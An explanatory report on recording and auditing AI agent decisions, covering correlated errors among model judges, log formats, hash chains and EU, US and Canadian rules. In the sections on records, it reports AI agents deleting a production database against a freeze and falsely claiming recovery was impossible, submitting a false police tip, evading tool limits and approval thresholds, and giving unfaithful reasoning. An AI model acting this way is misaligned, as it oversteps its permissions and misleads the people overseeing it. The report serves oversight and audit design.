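All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When the models agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. The items were often ambiguous and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for product labelling, a more practical task. It estimates that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than any single judge.

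Choosing a model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If both models accept a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate reduces them to 4.2%. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about 0.1, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Shared mistakes rose slightly under another way of reading the models' judgments. A company should therefore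 choose a checker mainly for its accuracy.

Even a different type of model can repeat the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with a classifier that outputs only probabilities. On the items where the classifier was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, whereas independent errors would produce 50.3%. Some of this agreement may reflect scoring conventions that the human raters followed but the models never saw.

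The evidence on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is more mixed. All the models tested in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) showed it when judging text about images. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that preferences for a model family varied, and that judges did not always favour their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that self-preference is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better.

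Reviewing work in a separate conversation helps somewhat, but less than early results suggested. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. A review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that produced the work. But a single review in that original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the fresh-session review.

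In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) then added models from other companies as reviewers. A fresh review by the original model plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from the difference between models. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original one.

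Executed checks are a better answer to the objection, because the result of a test doesn't depend on either model's judgment. In *OpenComputer* (2026), the verdicts of a program that inspected the final state of the software matched people's on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a language model that graded from screenshots. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* provides more direct evidence, since the gains on its three benchmarks came from a verifier that used the same model as the agent. On one mathematics problem, the agent at first gave the same wrong answer with and without the verifier. The answer differed from the right one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical check to detect. The verifier refuted it analytically, and the agent then corrected it.

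A model still chooses the check, and different models can make the same mistakes in that choice too. When Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Terra as the verifier, Terra corrected some errors in finding and interpreting evidence. But both models relied on the agent's repaired database, and both refuted the correct video program. In the checkout case, two models could both choose to test whether errors rose after the change, and the test would run correctly. Someone who knows about the sale should review which tests the models chose before anyone relies on the results.

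## Proposed formats for the record of an AI decision

If no record of the tests an agent chose survives, an engineer who knows about the sale can't review them. Two incidents show what such a record has to provide.

### Recording, noticing and explaining an action

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted a live production database that held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent then told him that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that a rollback had worked. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

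Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent about the deletion, it admitted running unauthorised commands and said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A command log could confirm the empty queries and the deletion, but not the panic. The agent had also given the false answer about backups, and a language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason influenced its action.

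The other incident began on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information on a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, which the police then found in the site's records, marked as spam.

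Recording an action, noticing it and explaining it are separate tasks. The false tip was on record from the first day, but the police knew nothing about it for almost 12 weeks. Lemkin noticed the deletion but got only the agent's own explanation. A general category doesn't explain much either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. That category describes what happened in Philadelphia but not why the model completed the form.

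### Three formats compared

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes the Decision Event Schema for systems that combine predictive models with business rules. It creates one record per decision, with six groups of fields:

- **Context:** what triggered the decision, and the inputs with their sources and versions.
- **Logic:** the rules applied, the model's version, output and confidence, and the final output.
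- **Boundary:** earlier decisions that fed into this one, and the systems that will use it.
- **Quality:** overall confidence, missing or stale data, and the level of risk.
- **Human override:** who changed the output, from what to what, and why.
- **Time:** the timestamp, sequence number, retention period and a link to the previous record.

Only ten fields are required in every record, and none of them holds an input or a reason. A minimal valid record of the checkout case could contain the output "reverse the change" and the time, but nothing about the data used to reach that decision.

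The schema also fits agents poorly. Solozobov excludes generative systems with open-ended output from its scope. A follow-up paper, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), rates how fully different systems could fill the six groups. A system of fixed rules could fill five, but agents could not completely fill any because they spread one decision across several models, tools and outside services. Solozobov based these ratings on analysis, not on trials of working systems.

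The Agent Execution Record suits root cause analysis better. Vispute and Kadam developed it at Oracle's cloud business and describe it in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). For each step, the agent writes down its intent, the tool call and result, what it observed, and what it inferred. The record also contains every version of the agent's plan, along with a verdict that includes a confidence score, an evidence chain and the causes the agent rejected.

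In their example, customers cannot connect to a database that runs on three machines. The agent looks up the database's network name, gets three addresses and rules out a naming fault. It then finds that the third machine's listener, the program that accepts connections, is down. The agent notes that this explains the failed connections but not why the listener is down, so it revises its plan and eventually finds that the machine ran out of memory. The evidence chain contains steps 2 to 4 but leaves out step 1, the name look-up, which didn't contribute to the verdict.

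In the example, the agent also makes an unsupported inference. It rejects a network failure on the grounds that step 1 showed all the machines were reachable. But step 1 only looked up their addresses, which doesn't require contacting them. The listener check in step 2 would have been better evidence. A reader can catch this mistake because the tool's output appears beside the agent's interpretation. The mistake also shows that an agent can fill in every field without establishing what it claims.

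Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, is concerned with whether an agent had permission to act. A policy checker outside the agent decides on each action. Four groups of existing controls, for networks, identities, devices and data, then enforce the decision. The record of an action a is

e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩

Π is the delegation chain, from the person who gave the order through every agent that passed it on. D(a) is the checker's decision, and C is the set of policy clauses it is based on. R contains a report from each group of controls on whether it carried out its part, χ links the record to related ones, and μ is a cryptographic seal.

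An agent has only the rights that every link in the chain holds. If a payments team may read and change settings but gives its agent read-only access, any agent further down the chain has at most read-only access. The checker can also allow an action with restrictions. In one of Tallam's examples, it lets an agent fetch a financial report but replaces personal details in the report with codes and bars the agent from sending anything outside the company for the rest of the session.

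Tallam argues that an auditor can reproduce a decision by reapplying the recorded clauses. But some clauses depend on what the agent did earlier in the session, and the six-part record has no component for that history, so the auditor would have to rebuild it from linked records, if those survive.

| | Decision Event Schema | Agent Execution Record | Five-plane evidence record |
|---|---|---|---|
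| Data used | Inputs with source and version | Every tool call with its result | Resources touched, but not what the data showed |
| Route to the conclusion | Rules applied; model output and confidence | Intent, observation and inference at each step | Policy clauses behind the permission |
| Alternatives | Other possible outputs, where available | Rejected causes and the step that ruled each out | None |
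| Authority | Rank of anyone who overrides | Chain from trigger to team to agent | Signed chain with the rights at each link |
| Human decisions | Person, reason, and output before and after | No dedicated field | Referral to a person, but no format for the reply |
| What happened next | Later records linked to the first | Recommended repair | Report from each group of controls |
| Protection from alteration | Hash chain, optional signature | Separate tool logs that the agent cannot edit | Hash chain and signatures |
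| Testing | Speed estimates based on other systems | Planned | Simulation |

All three are at an early stage of testing. Solozobov compared the schema with more than 25 existing formats and estimated its speed from published results for other logging systems. Vispute and Kadam have used their format with a working diagnostic agent, but they describe a planned evaluation and report no results. Tallam built the policy checker and ran it with simulated agents and controls. The checker calculated the agent's authority correctly for all 5,000 random delegation chains, and each decision took about 5 to 15 millionths of a second on average. None of the papers reports a test in which investigators used the records to find out why a decision was wrong, although that is the main reason to keep such records.

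### What a hash chain can reveal

The Decision Event Schema and the five-plane record both use a hash chain to expose tampering. Each entry's hash covers its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose a log has 100 entries and someone changes a time in entry 40 from 14:02 to 14:08. Entry 40 no longer matches its hash. If the forger calculates a new hash, entry 41 stops matching, because its hash depends on the old one. The forger then has to recalculate every hash through entry 100. Someone with full control of the log can do that, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of a later hash, or the entries need signatures made with a key the forger doesn't have.

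Deleting the newest entry doesn't break a hash chain, because no later entry depends on it. Tallam deleted one random entry from a log in each of 2,000 trials, and a hash chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed only deletions of the last entry. The rate would be higher for longer logs, because a random deletion is less likely to hit the last entry. But someone who wants to hide what an agent has just done would delete that entry. Detection rose to 100% when the system also regularly attested to the newest hash, although an entry written after the latest attestation could still be deleted unnoticed.

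A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. It would have preserved the Replit agent's false statement that recovery was impossible. It also cannot reveal an action that the software never logged. Sequence numbers expose a missing entry only if the software had numbered it.

Logging outside the agent reduces both problems. Vispute and Kadam place one recorder between the agent and its tools, a second on the commands it runs, and a third on the files it changes. The agent can read these logs but cannot edit them. After each session, a program compares them with the agent's own record to find invented steps, hidden steps and wrong details. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had requested Ashburn.

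Even an accurate log can be uninformative. Some of the Claude models in Anthropic's October report used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages. A log of only the tool's inputs would list the short link but not the page it led to.

### Whether the agent's reasoning belongs in the record

Vispute and Kadam want the record to include the agent's written reasons because tool logs can't supply them. An agent might check the listener because its plan covers each part of the system in turn, or because it noticed a listener code in an error message, and the tool call would be the same in both cases. A company that runs hundreds of investigations a day needs the reasons in a consistent form if it wants to know how often its agents change their plans, or what evidence tends to precede a wrong diagnosis. Vispute and Kadam add that medical notes and legal opinions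 are also self-reported, yet auditors rely on them.

They acknowledge that a model may make up a coherent reason after the decision or fill the fields with empty phrases. They also argue against extracting reasons from a model's ordinary messages, because those may be rationalisations too. A fixed field makes the reasons easier to count and compare, but does not make them more accurate.

Solozobov describes a control system called Faramesh, whose record deliberately leaves out the agent's reasoning. The record contains the requested action, the policy version, a hash of the system's state and the verdict. Anyone can use it to repeat the authorisation, but it doesn't show whether the action made sense. The Decision Event Schema similarly stores a model's version, output and confidence, but not its account of how it reached the output.

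Experiments give reason to treat a model's written reasoning with caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a model switched to the hinted answer, checked whether it mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. But Ren and Chang both found similar gaps in 2026, in models whose output contradicted their own notes or reasoning.

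Written reasoning can still help an investigator find a mistake. In the shipping failure that Gopal and Krishnan examined, the agent mentioned the decisive disk reads in its text and dismissed them. Without that text, engineers might have concluded that it had overlooked them. If a model mentions a piece of evidence, the evidence was probably available to it, but the absence of a mention proves little, as the experiment with hints showed.

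The record should include the agent's reasoning as context, in a field labelled as the agent's own statement. A checker should not count that field as support for a claim, but code can compare parts of it with the tool logs. For instance, if the agent wrote that it had ruled out a naming fault, the logs should contain a name look-up.

### Approvals and overrides

The Decision Event Schema has the most detailed rules for human decisions. If a person overrides a system, the record must include the original output, the new output, the time, the person's role or coded identity, and the reason. This prevents anonymous overrides. It also lets a company count all overrides, which matters because people can get so used to correcting a system that nobody asks why it needs correcting.

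The schema lists approval as a type of override but doesn't specify whether an approval that changes nothing counts as one. If such an approval doesn't count, the record need not name the engineer who let the agent proceed. The record would then leave out the most common human decision in operations, where agents often propose a change and a person agrees.

An approver's name and the time of approval also don't show that the approver examined the evidence. Solozobov suggests recording how long the person took, since an approval after two seconds is suspicious, but acknowledges that the record alone can't show whether a review was careful or a formality. Tallam warns that people approve everything when requests give too little context, and Mitchell and colleagues found the same. A record could list the evidence the approver opened. This would reveal approvals made without opening any evidence,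 but it wouldn't show whether an approver understood what they opened.

### Privacy, storage and the time to read

A detailed record can contain customers' data and employees' identities, which may conflict with privacy law. The Decision Event Schema recommends storing hashes instead of personal details. An auditor can then confirm that two inputs were the same but can't read them. If the company has erased the original, nobody can work out what the decision was based on. Hashing also protects data such as phone numbers poorly, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match.

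Another option Solozobov describes is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key. Authorised auditors can read the data while the key exists, and the company can delete the key if it has to erase the data. The encrypted text stays in place, so the hash chain remains intact.

Records of agents' decisions should take up little storage. Vispute and Kadam estimate that, in a simplified case, the record of a ten-step investigation takes up 25 to 130 kilobytes, compared with about 560 for a system that saves the agent's whole state at every step. At the upper figure, 500 investigations a day would produce about 24 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Keeping all the telemetry behind those investigations would cost far more. The record therefore needs a copy of the extracts that the agent used, or its evidence chain will eventually lead to deleted data.

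People's time is much scarcer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing files for the outside evaluator METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed.

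Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 50 years to finish. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked Anthropic whether it had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Even with a record format that ensures the logs exist, the company still has to assign someone to read them.

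Solozobov proposes keeping more detailed records for decisions with higher stakes. Every decision would get a record of 200 to 500 bytes. Those above a risk threshold would get 2 to 5 kilobytes, with the inputs and a shortened account of the logic, and high-stakes or unusual ones would get a full record of 5 to 20 kilobytes. Each record would include its level of detail, so an auditor could tell a deliberately short record from one with missing data.

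Shortening the record makes sense for a payment system that makes thousands of decisions a second. Solozobov estimates that full records become infeasible above about 100,000 decisions a second, even with the fastest methods. Agents such as EviRCA work much more slowly, so speed is rarely a reason to shorten their records.

The main weakness of scaling is that someone has to judge the stakes in advance. Filling in a web form looks routine, so the false tip might well have got only the shortest record. An agent can also split one large action into several small ones. In one of Tallam's examples, a support agent avoids the approval limit for refunds by issuing a series of smaller credits. Tallam proposes requiring approval for anything that gives a customer money, whatever the action is called. A company could likewise base the record's level of detail on an action's possible effects.

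Deleting records too early creates the same problem. By default, Vispute and Kadam's software keeps 50 investigations and deletes them after 14 days unless someone marks them for keeping. Under those settings, a record of the false tip could have been deleted long before the police heard about it. For agents that can change live systems, it is safer to keep a full record of every action and have people review higher-stakes actions more closely.

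### A record for the 14:02 change

The record below is for the version of the checkout example in which a sale began at 14:00. It combines the tool results and rival causes from the Agent Execution Record, the override fields from the Decision Event Schema, and the authority, enforcement and seal from the five-plane record. None of these formats has a field showing which parts of a causal claim have been tested, so the record below also includes a ledger like PRIME's. It could also include a CIVeX certificate or a Lean proof as further evidence.

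| Field | Record 4217, sealed at 14:31 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Alert at 14:07: checkout failures above 2% |
| Authority | The payments team lets the agent read data and propose changes, but not make them |
| Versions | Agent 12, model and prompt identifiers, rule set 8 |
| Agent's claim | "The configuration change at 14:02 caused the rise in checkout failures." |
| Evidence 1 | Configuration history: waiting time cut from 5 seconds to 1 at 14:02; all 20 servers loaded it by 14:04 |
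| Evidence 2 | Metrics: 0.5% of checkouts failed before 14:05, 6% afterwards |
| Evidence 3 | Traces: 50 of 50 sampled failures broke off after 1 second of waiting for the payment service |
| Evidence 4 | Sale calendar, added by the engineer: sale began at 14:00 |
| Attestation | Each tool signed its query, result and time; copies of the results stored |
| Ledger | Events occurred: true. Cause came first: true. Path connects them: true. Failures would not have risen without the change: unknown |
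| Rival cause | Extra traffic from the sale overloaded the payment service; not ruled out |
| Claim released | "Failures rose after the change, along a path that the change affects." |
| Agent's stated reason (context only) | "The timing and the one-second cut-off both match the new setting." |
| Proposed action | Restore the 5-second wait on all 20 servers |
| Human decision | Changed by on-call engineer P-31 at 14:28, after opening all four pieces of evidence: restore the old setting on 5 randomly chosen servers. Reason: the sale could explain the failures |
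| Enforcement | Deployment tool confirms the old setting on 5 servers at 14:30 and no change on the other 15 |
| Seal | Hash of record 4216, hash of this record, checker's signature; latest hash copied to a separate account every minute |

The result of the trial goes into a new record, because editing the sealed one would break the chain.

| Field | Record 4223, sealed at 14:47, linked to 4217 |
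|---|---|
| Evidence 5 | Metrics, 14:30 to 14:45: 71 of 1,190 checkouts failed on the 5 restored servers (6.0%), and 216 of 3,570 on the other 15 (6.1%) |
| Estimate | Difference of −0.1 percentage points; 95% interval from −1.6 to +1.5, treating checkouts as independent |
| Ledger | Failures would not have risen without the change: still unknown |
| Not ruled out | Repeat requests from the 15 unrestored servers may be slowing the payment service for all 20 |
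| Claim released | "Restoring the old setting on five servers did not measurably reduce their failures." |
| Human decision | P-31 refuses the wider reversal and asks the payments team to count repeat requests |
| Seal | Hash of record 4222, hash of this record, checker's signature |

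## What laws and supervisors require to be recorded

The online shop would probably have no legal duty to keep a record like 4217, but an EU bank with the same outage would have to keep at least part of it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to EU banks, insurers and payment firms since January 2025, requires them to record every incident in their computer systems and to identify, document and address the root causes. It doesn't specify what evidence establishes a root cause, so a bank could file the agent's sentence about the configuration change without testing whether the errors would have risen anyway.

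Laws on AI, data protection and banking leave a similar gap. Some require a log of what a system did, some require an explanation for the person affected, and some concern whether a model is sound in general. None of the laws described here expressly requires a company to keep evidence supporting the reason it gave for a particular decision.

### Which uses count as high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is used for. Annex III lists the uses. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. The table shows how the list applies to agents in business operations.

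| What the agent does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is on the list |
| Assigns shifts according to workers' past behaviour | Yes | So is allocating work by personal behaviour or traits |
| Scores a consumer who wants a loan | Yes | So is judging an individual's creditworthiness |
| Looks for card fraud | Usually not | The credit category excludes fraud detection |
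| Keeps the pressure in a public water supply within safe limits | Yes | It is a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Reorders warehouse stock | Usually not | Not on the list |
| Diagnoses failed checkouts | Usually not | Not on the list |

Infrastructure is the hardest category for operations teams to judge. Within critical digital infrastructure, Annex III covers only safety components, which protect people, property or the infrastructure itself from physical harm. The Act's recitals give fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. An agent that restarts a slow database in such a centre would usually fall outside the category, but it could fall within it if the company also let it control the alarms.

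A listed use can fall outside the category if the system performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, and poses no significant risk. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

### What the logs must contain, and for how long

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. This binds the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its own name on it. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

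- identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation

The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. These logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Companies can easily read this list too broadly. For example, BAUER GROUP's draft compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*, presents it as the minimum for high-risk systems in general.

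Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Unless another law provides otherwise, the retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months. A company that builds a hiring agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

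A log can meet these requirements without revealing that the reason for a decision is false. Suppose a hiring agent rejects an applicant for having less than two years of payroll experience. The log shows when the agent opened the CV, which version of the model ran, the score it gave and the rejection. But the program that converted the CV into text dropped the second page, which listed three more years of payroll work. Every entry in the log is accurate, so finding the mistake would require the original CV and the converted text, and Article 12 does not expressly require either. A regulator could argue that the conversion was an event relevant to identifying a risk, but a company would have to anticipate that argument.

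None of these logging duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain all three articles. The articles will now apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, from 2 August 2028. EU legislators wanted the technical standards to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

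Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not extend to critical infrastructure, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

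The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear. The postponement doesn't cover its chapter, which became applicable in August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. Anyone who invoked Article 86 before then would probably face a dispute over whether any system yet counted as high-risk.

### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

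An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives some people a right to an explanation. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

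A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which told her little about the assessment because the method was a trade secret. The score Dun & Bradstreet sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. It also told her that certain data about her had received equal weight.

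A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose to CK. The expert said this should include her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to each value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the other information.

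The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It held that a company must give a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it had sent CK, the company would have to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

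One way to do this, mentioned in the Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, suppose a company rejects applicants who score below 560. It could take an applicant who scored 540, change only her income from €1,700 a month to €1,900, and run the program again. If the new score is 565, the company can tell her that an extra €200 a month would have been enough.

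That is a causal claim about what would have happened under other conditions, like the untested part of the checkout claim. It is much easier to test because the company can rerun its program but can't repeat the afternoon of the outage. The rerun requires the original data and the same version of the model. A language model may also need several runs, since the same input can produce different answers. Even then, the test shows only how the program treats income, not whether the applicant would have failed to pay her bill, which is the prediction behind the refusal.

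The ruling therefore requires an explanation to match what the system did, but not proof that the system was right. Anthropic's experiments with hints showed that a model may leave out what influenced its answer, so a company that forwards an agent's own explanation without checking it can't be sure that it describes the procedure "actually applied".

CK did not get a general right to test the explanation herself. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. An outside body can therefore examine evidence that a company won't show its customer, if the evidence still exists.

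The evidence in this case would have had to last for years. An Austrian court found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum, would have had none left by then. The Act also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, which may oblige lenders to keep logs for longer, but it doesn't specify how long.

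The GDPR right does not cover an agent that diagnoses outages, because the diagnosis isn't a decision about a person. It also doesn't cover a hiring decision in which a manager genuinely weighs the agent's advice. Article 86 would cover that hiring decision, since it requires only that the decision be based on the system's output.

### Banks in Canada and the United States

Bank supervisors have long been concerned with model risk, the chance that a bank loses money or harms its customers because it relied on a faulty model. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. It defines a model broadly enough to include an agent, and the risks it lists include operational losses, so it could cover a bank's agent for diagnosing outages.

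Under the guideline, a bank should keep an inventory of its models. The entry for each model with more than negligible risk should list its version, owner, reviewer, approver, data sources, approved uses, limitations and review dates. Someone independent of the developers should assess whether the model is conceptually sound and performs well. The bank should also document the origin of the data used to develop it.

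These records describe the model, and the guideline does not expressly require logs of individual decisions. If a Canadian bank refused someone a loan, the inventory could show that the bank had approved version 4 of the model for consumer credit and when someone last reviewed it, but not which facts about the applicant led to the refusal. OSFI comes closer than the AI Act to asking for evidence that a system's reasoning is sound, but only in general.

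US federal guidance on model risk in banking now excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the guidance in April in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC issued it with the other two federal banking agencies, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, to replace guidance from 2011. Its definition of a model also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank had PRIME check an agent's claims, the guidance might therefore cover neither the agent nor the checker.

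The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. A footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* leaves the controls for systems outside the guidance to each bank's own governance. The agencies also said they would ask for information about banks' use of agents.

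The OCC returned to the subject in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The OCC explains that, following an executive order, it now uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and "Documentation & Auditability" is one of its 16 components.

The OCC's supervisory framework is useful for judging the risk of agents in operations. It bases risk on what could go wrong and how much authority a bank has handed over, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, but according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent is for, who can start it, which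 data it can read and what it can do.

Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk levels for AI examinations. Examiners don't have to use these.

The most relevant binding rule in the US, Regulation B, is much older than these documents. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and gives consumers the right to know the specific reasons a lender refused them credit. Under its official commentary, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Like the EU ruling, this requires the explanation to reflect how the decision was made. A lender that refused someone because of a wrong income figure would comply with this part of the rule by naming income as the reason.

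### Voluntary frameworks and the logging standard

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends limiting what agents can do, having people approve actions at significant points, and testing and monitoring agents throughout their use. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, includes a principle on auditability but does not bind companies either.

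ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. Companies follow ISO standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them. A logging standard could matter a great deal under the AI Act, because Article 12 leaves providers much of the choice of which events to log. If the European Commission formally recognised such a standard for the Act, a provider that followed it would be presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard would not by itself show whether the recorded events support a conclusion.

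| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Log of events | Evidence that the stated reason was supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Applies to EU financial firms | Yes, of incidents | Root causes documented, but no standard of proof |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not postponed, but depends on rules that are | No | No, only an explanation |
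| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Applies | Not expressly | The explanation must match the procedure actually applied |
| US Regulation B | Applies to lenders | Not expressly | The reasons must match the factors actually considered |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Takes effect in May 2027 | No, records are kept per model | For the model in general |
| US model-risk guidance | Not enforceable and excludes agents | No | No |
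| OCC framework for examiners | Not enforceable | No | No |
| Singapore framework and Consensus | Not binding | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Voluntary; a draft in 2025 | Its subject is logging | Creates no legal duty |

### Whether the law should require an evidence chain

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) makes a practical case for stronger duties. It argues that an organisation should be able to pick one real decision and quickly reconstruct it from records that others can check. The records should show what the system received and produced, who reviewed the output, what changed afterwards and which system was in use, because a written policy on responsible AI can't provide that information.

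Such a drill tests whether the records are usable without requiring a particular format. But a company could answer all of those questions about the rejected job applicant without noticing the missing page of the CV. The drill would also need to cover which evidence supported the stated reason, and whether anyone had compared that evidence with the original document.

Two companies made related arguments to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. Certavixx Technologies regards the lack of a standard, time-stamped record as a risk in itself, because supervisors can't tell whether a bank's controls worked for a particular decision. 11 AI and Blockchain Development objects that logs written by the system being examined are neither signed nor tamper-evident, and that reviewing a payment afterwards is little help if nobody can reverse it. Both companies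 may benefit from new requirements, but the objection about logs is still a fair criticism of Article 12, which does not mention signatures or protection from tampering.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that ordinary system logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised, and a list of tool calls and model versions doesn't capture either. The wording of Article 12 gives this argument some support because it requires logs of events relevant to risk. But the argument is still an interpretation, and the logging duty doesn't apply yet.

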